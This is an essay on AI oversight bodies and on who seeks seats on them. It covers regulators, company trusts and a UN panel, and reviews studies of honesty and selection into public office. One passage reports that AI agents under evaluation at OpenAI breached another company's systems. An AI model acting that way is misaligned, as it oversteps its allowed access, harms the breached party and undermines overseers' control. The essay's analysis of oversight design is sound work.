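# Who seeks seats on powerful AI oversight bodies, and how to select against the wrong people

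## Oversight bodies for advanced AI and what a seat on one is worth

An AI oversight body is a board, committee, panel, trust or inspection team that checks the companies developing advanced AI and can report on, delay or block what they do. Some belong to governments, some to the companies, and one to the United Nations. Most are very new. Their members can influence whether a company may release a product worth billions of dollars, and some see the company's secrets before any other outsider. People may therefore want a seat for reasons that have little to do with the public good, so whoever sets up such a body has to think about who will seek one.

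### The kinds of oversight body

The European Union's AI Office is a government regulator with real powers over developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand technical documents, evaluate models, order companies to correct faults and impose fines, as 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, set out for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The fines run up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the European Commission, to which the Office belongs, can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reported. It is a small operation for such a task. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put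 the staff of the evaluation unit at 36, so a single official there may carry a good deal of discretion. (A regulator has posts where a board has seats, but the problem of who wants them is the same.)

The US Congress has created no such agency, but Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one in September 2026. Their bill would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, as Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a cabinet-level agency with an advisory board of AI experts. The agency would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their life, supervise the removal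 of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligent system. Individuals who evaded the rules could face 20 years in prison.

The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. It also went against principles that all 20 G20 members had just endorsed, which advise against new AI-specific regulators, according to Forkast. Still, the proposal helps show what a seat could be worth, because advanced development could not resume until the department acted, a degree of control over an industry that few public offices have.

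Officials can also gain power over releases without a new agency. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. Officials who handle such approvals have something to offer both the customers and the developer.

A legislative committee holds hearings, questions witnesses, publishes findings and can prepare laws, but it does not license models. Few legislatures have a committee for AI alone, so a committee with a wider remit often handles the subject. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, Sanders wrote of taking up AI as ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. Members of such a committee have already won an election,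 and they may have wanted the seat before they became interested in AI.

Company oversight bodies are boards and trusts, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has both. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares with no economic value. These shares generally let the trust elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, named four trustees that month: Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and Stubbs. A fifth seat was vacant.

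Observers disagree about how much power the trustees have. A Wall Street Journal article, which appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported that the trust can block important decisions under terms the company had not disclosed. In early October, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found nothing in the company's charter that would let other shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Three weeks later, after the share filing became public, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If Mowshowitz is right, the trustees' decisions bind the company only as long as those two groups choose not to overrule them, which makes a seat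 less valuable to anyone who wants it for the power.

The international expert panel is the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Its first thematic brief, which the panel released on 21 September and announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), examined how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The panel assesses evidence and doesn't license anything, so its influence depends on whether governments believe it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments want assessments that take account of political realities,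 scientists need freedom from political influence, and institutions that fail to balance the two lose authority.

Finally, some assessors work inside the laboratories but are employed by outside organisations. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given access similar to an employee's to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

### What a seat gives its holder

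The most obvious benefit of a seat is a vote on releases. The vote's value to an outside party depends on the money at stake and the chance that one vote is decisive. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, by Mowshowitz's account, or about $183 million a day. If a new model would bring in a tenth of that revenue and a licensing board held it back for 30 days, the company would postpone or lose roughly $550 million in sales.

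On a nine-member board that decides by majority, changing one vote from "no" to "yes" affects the result only if the other eight members split four to four. If each of the eight were equally likely to vote either way, that would happen in 70 of 256 cases, or 27%, and the changed vote would be worth about $150 million on average to a developer who wanted approval. If each had an 80% chance of voting "yes", the chance of a tie would fall to 4.6%, and the average value of the changed vote to about $25 million. These amounts are only illustrative, and a company does not wholly lose the sales it makes a month late, but both amounts are far larger than any salary a public board is likely to pay.

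A vote of this kind attracts people who care strongly about AI, including those who think it could kill everyone and those who think delaying it will lead to deaths. It also attracts candidates backed by someone with a stake in the decision. The backer may be the company under review, a rival that gains from that company's delay, or an investor, who can gain from either outcome. Screening out only friends of the industry would therefore miss some of these candidates.

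Secret information is useful even to a member who never casts a deciding vote. Anthropic's trustees have the power to receive advance notice of certain board actions that may materially affect the business, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Once a company's shares are publicly traded, a dishonest trustee could profit from such notice. Competitors and foreign intelligence services would be interested in the kind of technical documents that the EU's AI Office can demand. Honest researchers also want this access, since they may have no other way to study the most capable systems. An appointer may therefore find it hard to tell them from spies by reading application letters.

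The public standing that comes with a seat matters most to people who have less of it. Bernanke had led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis and won a Nobel Prize before he joined the trust (Anthropic, 2026), and he probably lent the trust more prestige than he gained. A mid-career academic or a campaigner gains more than they lend. This standing is also fragile, because it rests on a reputation for independence. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged close ties between the UN panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Byline Times reported that the UN then acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such allegations can damage the reputation that drew honest members to the panel.

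Almost any seat brings contacts. A trustee at Anthropic deals with the company's leaders and helps elect directors, who in October 2026 included the co-founder of Netflix and the chief executive of Novartis, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. These contacts are useful to consultants, fundraisers and people about to start companies, and also to a public-spirited member who wants to warn someone able to act.

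The last benefit is the prospect of a later job. In August 2026, Kahn reported, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the Long-Term Benefit Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing in Kahn's account suggests that he acted improperly as a trustee. Anthropic says its trustees have no financial stake in the company, but that condition covers only what they own while they serve. It doesn't cover the interest of a trustee who hopes to work there later. Job prospects appeal most to mid-career people, who are often also the ones with current technical knowledge.

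### Three problems that need different remedies

People decide for themselves whether to seek a position, so applicants differ from everyone else. Social scientists call this self-selection. Self-interested candidates, meaning those who would use the seat mainly for personal power, money or an outside party's benefit, have more reason to apply as the benefits above grow. A person who wants only to do the job well may notice mainly the workload, the scrutiny and the loss of other income.

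An oversight body is captured when it serves those it oversees, or another narrow interest, instead of the public. The revolving door is the movement of people between an overseer and the industry it oversees, in either direction. It can lead to capture if officials go easy on a future employer or bring an old employer's assumptions with them. It also brings in expertise that a regulator may be unable to get any other way, so movement alone does not prove capture. A body can also fall under a company's influence without anyone changing jobs. 高 reported that after the Hugging Face breach, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Overseers who depend on a company to tell them what happened may come to see events as the company does, even if they are honest.

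A licensing board that approves every application for three years may have received only sound ones. If some were unsound, there are at least three possible explanations. Self-interested people may have obtained seats and voted for their patrons. Honest members may have changed in office because they befriended company staff, feared a fight or hoped for a job. Or the people who would have asked hard questions may never have applied, leaving the board to well-meaning members who lacked the knowledge or the nerve to refuse anyone.

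Background checks, tests and conflict rules can keep self-interested candidates off an oversight body, but they do little about an honest member who changes while in office. Limits on later jobs, fixed terms and the rotation of inspectors between companies address that problem. Attracting people who would not otherwise apply requires better pay, active recruitment or a less punishing job. A remedy for one problem can make another worse. For example, a long ban on industry work after leaving office reduces a future employer's influence on members, but it also gives a 35-year-old engineer a strong reason not to apply.

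### From applicants to members

Who sits on an oversight body depends on who applies, who is screened out, who chooses, and what happens to members in office. Suppose, for example, that 100 people apply for nine seats and 20 of them are self-interested. Choosing at random would give those 20 an average of 1.8 seats. If a screen first rejects half of the self-interested applicants and, by mistake, a tenth of the others, 10 of the remaining 82 candidates are self-interested, and choosing at random gives them an average of 1.1 seats.

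An appointer can undo this improvement. If the appointer is twice as likely to pick any given self-interested candidate as any other, perhaps because such candidates are more agreeable, self-interested members hold about 1.9 seats on average, slightly more than with no screen. Recruiting twice as many public-spirited applicants reduces that average to about 0.6 of a seat, given a neutral appointer and the same imperfect screen. In each of these cases, members may also change after they take office. If one in ten of the honest members comes to serve a narrow interest, the body gains almost one more compromised member, which better selection will not prevent.

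The percentages here are invented, because nobody has measured them for AI bodies. The UN panel first met in March 2026, and the AI Office had held its enforcement powers for four months by early December. Anthropic's trust is older, but it has five seats, and one trustee's move to the company is not enough to establish a rate. Almost all the evidence on who seeks oversight posts, and on how the posts change them, comes from laboratory experiments, other regulators, intelligence oversight committees and ordinary company boards, so most conclusions about AI bodies are arguments by analogy.

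A handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems, so an overseer who wants to keep working in the field may have few possible employers other than the companies under review. That would tend to make the revolving door a bigger danger than it is for, say, a food inspector. The sums are also unusually large. Reuters, in the KSL report, gave Anthropic's expected valuation as $1.5 trillion. But many people in AI believe the technology threatens human survival, and that belief might attract good candidates who would never apply to a duller regulator, though no one has yet tested whether it does.

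## Who puts themselves forward for positions of power

The closest evidence on who would seek a seat on an AI oversight body comes from tests of would-be politicians, students who hope to work for the government, police applicants, and participants in laboratory experiments who wanted to manage a team. In some groups, the people who came forward were less honest than average or did the job worse, while in others they were more trustworthy or more able. Much seems to depend on what the position offers, which the body's designer can partly control.

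### Honesty-humility and running for office

Honesty-humility is a personality trait covering sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. Psychologists measure it by questionnaire as one of six broad traits in the HEXACO model. The older, better-known Big Five model does not include it. People who score low are more willing to manipulate others or break rules for their own gain, and care more about status.

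To find out whether such people are drawn to politics, van de Wardt, Bundi and colleagues surveyed 11,610 people in Canada, Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland for *Too honest and humble to run for office?* (2025). Respondents rated 24 statements about themselves, four for each trait, on a seven-point scale. They also said whether they had ever thought about running for political office, whether they felt at least somewhat qualified, whether anyone had asked them to run, and whether they had run. After adjusting for country, gender, age, income, education, interest in politics and a few other characteristics, the researchers found that people with lower honesty-humility were more likely to answer "yes" to each of the four questions.

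| Answer | Fall in probability from the 25th to the 75th percentile of honesty-humility | Probability at the lowest possible score | Probability at the highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had thought about running | 6 percentage points | 38% | 13% |
| Felt at least somewhat qualified | 9 points | 65% | 29% |
| Someone had asked them to run | 2 points | 14% | 6% |
| Had run | 3 points | 21% | 2% |

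Few people score near either end of the scale, so the percentile comparison, which corresponds to moving from 4.5 to 6 on the seven-point scale, is a better guide to differences between ordinary people than the large gaps in the last two columns. Its difference of three percentage points is still large for something as uncommon as running for office, which only 773 respondents had ever done. Most of the difference in running came from people with very low honesty scores. Moderately honest people were not much more likely to have run than very honest ones.

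People low in honesty-humility were more likely to have run for office in each of the five countries, although the countries' electoral systems differ a good deal. No other trait in the model was as consistently related to both ambition and recruitment. Extraverts, for example, felt more qualified than other people but were slightly less likely to have run.

It is harder to say why people low in honesty-humility reach the ballot more often. They may promote themselves more, so that party recruiters notice them. Recruiters may prefer them, perhaps because they seem tough and sure of themselves. Or they may be more likely to accept when someone asks. This survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because van de Wardt and colleagues questioned only the citizens. They had no record of whom the recruiters considered, what the recruiters knew about each person or who turned down an invitation.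 An experiment could separate the explanations by asking recruiters to choose between invented candidates with randomly varied traits.

If self-promotion explains the pattern, a committee filling an oversight board should do better by looking for quiet, well-qualified people than by waiting for applications. If recruiters like people low in honesty-humility, a search committee could bring in at least as many of them as an open call would.

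The survey has other limits. It recorded people's traits and their history of seeking office at the same time, so the results don't rule out that seeking or holding office changed some people's personalities. The researchers thought this unlikely, because personality is very stable after about age 30. They also did not ask which office people had sought or whether they had won it. Most had probably stood for local office, which has far more seats.

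Sendinc and Hatemi (2023), in *Do we only have narcissists to choose from?*, found a similar pattern in the United States. They asked a large, nationally representative sample of Americans whether they were narcissists. People who described themselves that way were more interested in political office and more likely to have run for it. Earlier studies had linked narcissism only to wanting office. However, a single blunt question will miss narcissists who don't see themselves as such. Narcissism also overlaps mainly with the modesty part of honesty-humility, so a narcissist may still be honest about money.

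In *House of Cards or West Wing?* (Schumacher and Zettler, 2019), however, 239 candidates for Denmark's national parliament reported much higher honesty-humility on a HEXACO questionnaire than a sample of ordinary citizens did. The more experienced candidates also scored higher than the newcomers. A national difference cannot explain these results, because Danes in the five-country survey showed the same negative pattern as everyone else.

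Van de Wardt and colleagues suggested two ways to reconcile the results. Candidates who know they are answering as politicians have more reason to flatter themselves than anonymous members of the public do. Or people low in honesty-humility may be common in local politics but less likely to reach the national parliament. The second explanation would be encouraging for oversight bodies, because it would mean that colleagues who watch someone work for years can judge that person's character.

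Some politicians admit to unattractive traits. *Who Are the "Dark" Politicians?* (Maier, Dian and Oschatz, 2022) analysed answers from 1,632 candidates in six German state elections. The candidates rated statements about wanting rivals to fail, punishing people who cross them and keeping information to use against others. On average they reported moderate levels of such traits, and those who reported more of them also scored much lower on honesty-humility. Self-reports can therefore reveal differences between candidates, even if candidates flatter themselves. But the study had no comparison group of ordinary citizens, so it doesn't show whether candidates have more of these traits than the people who vote for them.

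### Cheating at dice and wanting a government job

A questionnaire about honesty depends on people answering it honestly. Economists avoid this problem by giving people a chance to cheat for money. In one common method, a person rolls a die in private, or guesses how it will land, and earns more for reporting a better result. Nobody can prove that any one report is false, but someone who does far better than chance over dozens of rounds has almost certainly cheated.

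Hanna and Wang (2013), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, used this method with 669 final-year students in Bangalore, India. Each student rolled a die 42 times, unobserved, and wrote down the results, earning half a rupee for every point. An honest player averages 3.5 points a roll, or 147 in total, and reaches 173 only about once in a hundred attempts, so about seven of 669 honest students would reach it. Nearly 230 students, or 34%, reported totals that high.

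The students who reported more points were more likely to want a government job. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) in a student's total went with a 4.2 percentage point increase in the chance of preferring one. Students in the top half of scorers were 6.3 percentage points more likely to prefer a government job than those in the bottom half, though this cruder comparison was less statistically certain.

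To test whether cheating in the dice game predicts misconduct at work, Hanna and Wang also gave the game to 165 government nurses, who played for sweets because the researchers could not pay them cash. A separate project had already recorded the nurses' attendance through surprise visits over two years. Nurses who reported above-median totals were about 7 percentage points more likely to be missing from work without a legitimate reason. This supports using the game as a measure of dishonesty outside the game, but the result lost conventional statistical significance when Hanna and Wang removed their adjustments for the nurses' characteristics and for the design of the attendance project.

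In Denmark, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, tried a similar game with 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. Graduates in these subjects fill many of the country's senior government posts. Each student thought of a number from one to six, saw a die land on the screen and then reported the number he or she had thought of. A match won 2 kroner, or about 33 US cents. Over 40 rounds an honest student would average 6.7 matches. Barfort and colleagues turned each student's total into an estimated cheat rate, meaning the share of rounds in which the student reported dishonestly:

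cheat rate = 6/5 × (matches ÷ 40 − 1/6)

For example, 20 matches in 40 rounds give a cheat rate of 40%. A student who claimed a win in 16 rounds regardless of the result would get 16 matches from those rounds and about four more by luck in the other 24.

The students in Denmark cheated 42% of the time on average. Around 15% hardly cheated at all, while about 20% cheated practically every time. Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices, out of eight, cheated less than the others, 36% of the time compared with 46%.

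| | India | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Hanna and Wang | Barfort and colleagues |
| Participants | 669 final-year students | 862 students of law, economics and political science |
| Game | Report 42 private die rolls | Report 40 guesses after seeing the die |
| Amount of cheating | 34% of students scored as high as the luckiest 1% of honest players would | Students cheated in 42% of rounds on average |
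| Who preferred government work | Students who cheated more | Students who cheated less |
| Students who gave more to charity in a separate game | Less likely to want government work | More likely to want government work |

Money explains part of the Danish pattern. Students who cared a lot about pay cheated more and were less interested in public service, while those who gave more to charity cheated less and were more interested in it. Allowing for these two characteristics reduced the gap in cheating by 30%. Starting pay for these graduates was about 5,000 kroner (roughly $830) a month lower in government jobs than in private ones, so people who mainly wanted money had a reason to choose private jobs.

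Barfort and colleagues then asked the students which sector they would choose at nine different pay gaps. When private jobs paid 20,000 kroner a month more, students choosing the public sector cheated 31% of the time and students choosing the private sector 43%. The difference shrank as public pay rose, and once public jobs paid at least 10,000 kroner more than private ones, the students choosing the public sector cheated more. These choices were hypothetical, but the next section covers experiments in which employers actually changed what they offered. The students' other answers about careers seem to have been sincere, since they predicted the jobs of the 155 who had graduated and found work by the end of 2017.

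Hanna and Wang set out a simple model that helps make sense of the contrast between the two countries. Leaving aside the cost of entrance exams, a person applies for a government job if

k + g(P, C) > f(A)

Here k is the government salary, f(A) is what a private employer would pay someone with ability A, and g is whatever else the person gets out of the job. The value of g increases with the person's desire to serve the public, P, and with their willingness to cheat, C. Someone who could earn a high private salary will apply only if g is large, and either motive can make it large. Willingness to cheat adds a lot to g where officials can easily take bribes. Where they can't, the people who accept lower pay are more likely to be those who want to serve.

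This could explain both results, but no one has shown that it does. India and Denmark differ in many ways besides pay and corruption, and neither study changed the opportunities for corruption to see who would respond. Barfort and colleagues also cited an Indonesian study that found no relationship between wanting a government job and offering bribes in a laboratory game. The safest conclusion is that public service does not consistently attract either honest or dishonest people.

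Selecting the most able Indian applicants would not have changed the average level of dishonesty, because cheating predicted an interest in government about equally well among more able and less able students.

### People who want to be in charge

An honest applicant can still be bad at the job. *How do you identify a good manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who want to lead are good at it, using 555 participants at a laboratory in Essex, England. Everyone first rated, from 1 to 10, how much they wanted to be a manager. In about half of the sessions, the researchers gave the job to the people who wanted it most (96 managers). In the rest, they chose managers by lot (90 managers).

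The researchers randomly assigned each manager to lead four different three-person teams. Each team had eight minutes to solve numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and its score was its lowest result across the three types. The manager therefore had to match people to problems, notice which type was falling behind and keep everyone motivated. Managers and workers earned the same on average, but only the managers' pay depended on the team's performance.

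Teams led by the people who most wanted the job scored about 0.1 standard deviations lower than teams led by managers drawn by lot, equivalent to the average team slipping from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The evidence for this difference is not very strong. The basic estimate was 0.13 standard deviations, and a gap that large in either direction would appear about 9 times in 100 if the two methods were equally good. Adjusting for the teams' skills and other characteristics brought the estimate closer to 0.1. Weidmann and colleagues can be fairly confident that the keenest people were not much better than those drawn by lot, and it is likely but less certain that they were worse.

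The experiment may also understate the effect of wanting power, because the people drawn by lot were not especially reluctant. Their average rating was 6 out of 10, and some wanted the job very much. The experiment therefore compared keen people with a normal mixture, which is also the comparison that matters to an appointer deciding whether to rely on volunteers.

Overconfidence is a plausible reason for the result. People who strongly wanted to manage overrated their own performance by about 0.4 standard deviations more than other people did. Among the managers who got the job because they wanted it, those who thought they had the best people skills tended to be worse managers and to do worse on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. These analyses were exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not committed to them in advance.

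Extraverts, people comfortable with risk, and men were keener than others to be in charge. But among managers chosen by lot, none of these traits made someone better at the job. A body that relies on people to put themselves forward could therefore lose good candidates, including many women, without gaining anything.

Choosing managers by skill would have done much better than either method. Before the experiment, participants had taken a test of economic decision-making, which required them to allocate limited resources and handle a lot of numbers. Weidmann and colleagues used the managers drawn by lot to estimate what would happen if an employer appointed the top-scoring third. Those managers would have been about 0.7 standard deviations better than the ones who most wanted the job, and clearly better than the average manager drawn by lot. A team would have to replace an ordinary worker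 with one from the top 1% to gain as much.

That estimate rests on only about 30 high-scoring managers, so the true advantage could be a good deal smaller. A field study supports the general finding, however. At a large South American retailer, the same test predicted which store managers performed well. It would not necessarily predict who can judge whether an AI system is safe to release, and an oversight board would need tests closer to its own work. The experiment also tells us nothing about honesty, since the managers earned more by doing the job properly. (The separate question of how people behave once a lottery has made them leaders belongs to the section on drawing members by lot.)

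### Police applicants and Swedish politicians

A police officer has authority over other people and some freedom in how to use it, as an AI inspector would. That freedom could attract bullies. In *Trust the Police?* (2016), Friebel, Kosfeld and Thielmann looked for signs of this among 459 people who had just applied to join the police in two German states. The police had not yet interviewed, tested or trained them, so any difference from other people must have come from who chose to apply. The researchers compared the applicants with 959 students from academic high schools, which award the qualification that police recruits need.

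Both groups played a trust game in which two players start with €100 each. The first can send some or all of that money to the second, and the researchers triple the amount sent. The second player then either keeps everything or shares it so that both end up with the same amount. If the first player sends the full €100, the second has €400 and can either keep it or return €200. About 80% of the police applicants shared in that case, compared with 75% of the students. When the first player sent only €50, the figures were 82% and 75%.

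In another game, participants judged how two strangers had treated each other and could spend up to €160 of their own money to reward or punish either one. Each euro spent raised or lowered that player's payoff by €2 and earned the participant nothing. Police applicants spent about €41 on average and students about €36. Applicants were more willing to give up their own money to enforce fair behaviour, and they used both rewards and punishments.

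The differences are modest, but they remained after adjustments for age, gender, family background and attitude to risk. A bigger worry is that helpful people may have been more likely to take part. Friebel and colleagues estimate that only about 12% of the invited police applicants completed the experiment, compared with 21% of the students. Some applicants may also have suspected that the police would see their choices, although the researchers told them otherwise.

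An average can also hide a few dangerous people. Friebel and colleagues cited earlier theoretical work showing that organisations with a strong mission can attract extreme types as well as public-spirited ones, which might explain recurring scandals over police violence. Their own results could not rule that out.

The German police are also unusually well regarded. More than 80% of Germans say they trust police officers, compared with about half of Americans. In its summary of the study, the American Economic Association cautioned that the results might differ in places such as Mexico or Greece, where reports of police corruption are more common. Much as in the dice games, an institution that people see as clean and devoted to the public seems to attract people who want to work in such a place.

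Politics can also attract able people. In *Who Becomes A Politician?* (2017), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues used detailed records on Sweden's entire population to study all its municipal politicians and national legislators. They found that the politicians were more able on average than the people they represented, and called the system an "inclusive meritocracy". Economic theory gave reasons to expect otherwise, because able people give up more income when they enter politics and can benefit from good government while leaving the work to someone else.

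This is evidence that an AI body could attract talented people even when they could earn more elsewhere. It is weaker evidence of who would volunteer, because Swedish parties and voters had already chosen these politicians from those willing to serve. Able people can also be dishonest, as the Indian students showed.

### What to expect for an AI seat

If a government openly advertised seats on a powerful AI licensing board, the applicants would probably be more confident and more interested in status than equally qualified people who did not apply. They might also be somewhat less honest. This is a guess based on studies of politicians and laboratory managers, which mostly found modest effects. Most applicants would still be ordinary, decent people.

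A modest effect can matter on a small board, though. Suppose that 10% of qualified people would abuse a seat. If they are one and a half times as likely to apply as everyone else, they make up about 14% of applicants. If everyone else is one and a half times as likely to apply as they are, they make up about 7%. A board of nine chosen at random from a large pool would include at least one would-be abuser 75% of the time in the first case and 47% of the time in the second. The numbers are invented, but they show that attracting better applicants helps a lot and that even a good pool needs screening.

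Several features of the seat could affect whether it attracts honest or dishonest people, and the most important is probably how much a dishonest member could gain. Suppose an AI engineer could earn $900,000 a year in industry and would earn $250,000 on the board. In Hanna and Wang's model, the engineer will apply only if the seat's other benefits are worth at least $650,000 a year to them. The chance to help prevent a disaster could be worth that much to someone who cares enough about it. So could the chance to sell a vote or secret information, since one vote on a major release might be worth tens of millions of dollars to a developer. Low pay therefore keeps out greedy people only if the board also stops members from making money on the side. If it doesn't, low pay may drive away moderately public-spirited people and leave the very dedicated and the very corrupt.

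People who strongly fear advanced AI, or fear delaying it, have a powerful reason to accept a pay cut to serve on an oversight board. They may be honest and still be unwilling to judge a particular system on the evidence. An honesty questionnaire would not detect this, so a board that wanted open-minded members would have to test for open-mindedness separately.

The selection method also affects who gets a seat. A public contest rewards self-promotion, which comes more easily to people low in modesty. Self-promotion matters less when a search committee approaches candidates privately, but this gives the recruiters' own tastes more influence. Company trusts would be more exposed to that influence because they can fill their seats by invitation.

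Prestigious positions probably attract different people from routine ones. Someone who wants status will find a seat that brings television interviews and meetings with chief executives more appealing than a job reading test reports in a secure room. In legislatures, demand for seats on intelligence committees is weak, as a later section describes. Unglamorous work might attract applicants who are more honest on average, but too few of them to choose from.

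On this evidence, a technical inspector at a public regulator is the AI post most likely to attract honest people without special effort. The pay is usually below what industry offers, the purpose is clear, and close supervision limits a single inspector's scope for private gain. Danish administrators and German police officers are in roughly the same position. A licensing board whose members have casting votes, wide discretion and little supervision offers conditions closer to those that seem to attract cheats.

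These patterns may also reinforce themselves. Barfort and colleagues pointed out that if dishonest people seek posts where they expect to profit, a corrupt institution will attract more of them, while a clean one will deter them. An AI body's first members, and how it handles its first scandal, could therefore influence who applies for years afterwards.

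## Pay, recruitment and tests: how to change who applies

The designer of an oversight body decides what a seat pays, how the advertisement describes it, whether to wait for applications or seek out candidates, and which tests to use. Economists have studied the first two choices in field experiments where a real employer or organiser varied its offer at random and researchers recorded who applied. The experiments took place in poorer countries and mostly involved much humbler jobs than a seat on an AI board, so they are a better guide to the direction of people's response to an offer than to its size.

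### Higher pay in Mexico and Uganda

In 2011 the Mexican government set out to hire 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent areas. It randomly announced one of two salaries at each recruitment site, and *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2012) used this to measure how higher pay changes the applicant pool. The announced salary was 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) at 65 sites and 3,750 pesos at the other 41, according to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. The 2,254 applicants sat a three-hour exam covering intelligence, personality and interest in public service.

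Applicants at the better-paid sites scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test and had earned 22% more in their last jobs. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on the measures of personality and motivation for public service, so the extra money did not seem to put off public-spirited people. Of the people the government offered the higher salary, 58% accepted, compared with 43% of those it offered the lower one.

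Anyone answering questions about compassion in a job exam has a reason to exaggerate. That would produce a difference between the two groups only if the abler people attracted by the higher salary were also better at guessing what the examiners wanted to hear. The researchers did not follow the agents after they started work, so nobody knows whether the better-paid recruits did better work.

In Uganda, advertising higher pay had a drawback. BRAC, a large development charity, recruits women there as part-time community health promoters. They visit households to give advice and check on pregnant women, and earn money by selling medicines, soap and other goods. Earnings vary so much that Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, could truthfully describe the same job in three ways. Some women read that they would earn "up to" 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), some "up to"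 30,000, and some "at least" 7,000.

Advertising higher earnings for a community health job in Uganda attracted 36% more applicants, but women who had already volunteered in health care were less likely to apply, according to BRAC University's summary of *Financial Incentives as Signals*. A separate group of women read the recruitment leaflets but could not apply. Among them, seeing the highest earnings figure raised the share who thought the job put making money ahead of community health from 40% to 47%, according to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*. Recruits who had seen that figure were about 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years than those who had seen the lowest, and they carried out fewer checks on mothers before and after birth.

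Some of them may have left because they were disappointed by their earnings. A woman who expected 200,000 shillings and earned a tenth of that had good reason to leave, however public-spirited she was. The fall in applications from past volunteers is better evidence that the advertisement changed who applied, because it happened before anyone started work.

### Careers, community and status

An experiment in Zambia dealt with disappointment by giving every recruit the same information after hiring. In 2010, when the government was creating the post of community health worker, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, randomly assigned 48 districts to one of two recruitment posters. One advertised skills, contact with medical experts and a route to becoming a nurse or clinical officer. The other read, "Want to serve your community?" All the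 recruits then trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects, so later differences in their work should reflect who had applied.

Ashraf and colleagues reasoned that a person applies if

p × U − c > V

Here p is the chance of getting the job, U is what the job is worth to that person, c is the cost of applying, and V is the value of their best alternative. U includes the satisfaction of helping others, and V rises steeply with ability, so a very able person will apply only if they care a great deal about helping others. Better career prospects raise U for everyone, which brings in abler people but also some who care less about the community. Those who care less do little harm if the employer hires the ablest applicants, who are also the most public-spirited, but an employer who chose at random would hire some of the less caring ones.

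The results broadly fitted this account. Among the 1,585 people who came to interview, those from the career districts had exam scores about a fifth of a standard deviation higher. They were somewhat less public-spirited on average, though that difference could easily be due to chance, and the top-ranked applicants in the two groups were about equally public-spirited. Local panels hired mainly on skills. The recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits, and the share of underweight young children in their areas was 25% lower. These effects are surprisingly large for a change in a poster's wording, but they are consistent with separate clinic records, which showed 30% more women giving birth at health centres.

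In Pakistan, an appeal to public service worked better than an appeal to self-interest. Gulzar and Khan (*Good Politicians*, 2024) worked with a local charity to encourage 9,310 men in 192 villages to stand for new village councils. The organisers told everyone when the elections were and who could stand. In 72 villages they added that members could improve schools and clinics and help the poor. In another 72 they said members would gain respect, influence and political connections. In the remaining 48 they added nothing.

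About 4% of the men who heard the public-service message stood for election, compared with 3% of those who heard only the basic facts and 2% of those who heard about respect and influence. Voters also elected more of the first group. A year later, the gap between how councils spent their budgets and what residents wanted was 13% smaller in the public-service villages than in the villages that had heard about respect and influence. Gulzar and Khan had registered their analysis of candidacy and election in advance, but not their analysis of spending, so the spending result deserves less confidence. The public-service message may have improved the match by drawing in better-educated candidates, according to J-PAL's *Motivating Citizens to Seek Political Office in Pakistan*.

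The message worked at public meetings but made no detectable difference in private conversations. Neighbours at the meetings may have urged suitable people to stand, or candidates may have liked others to see that they were standing for good reasons.

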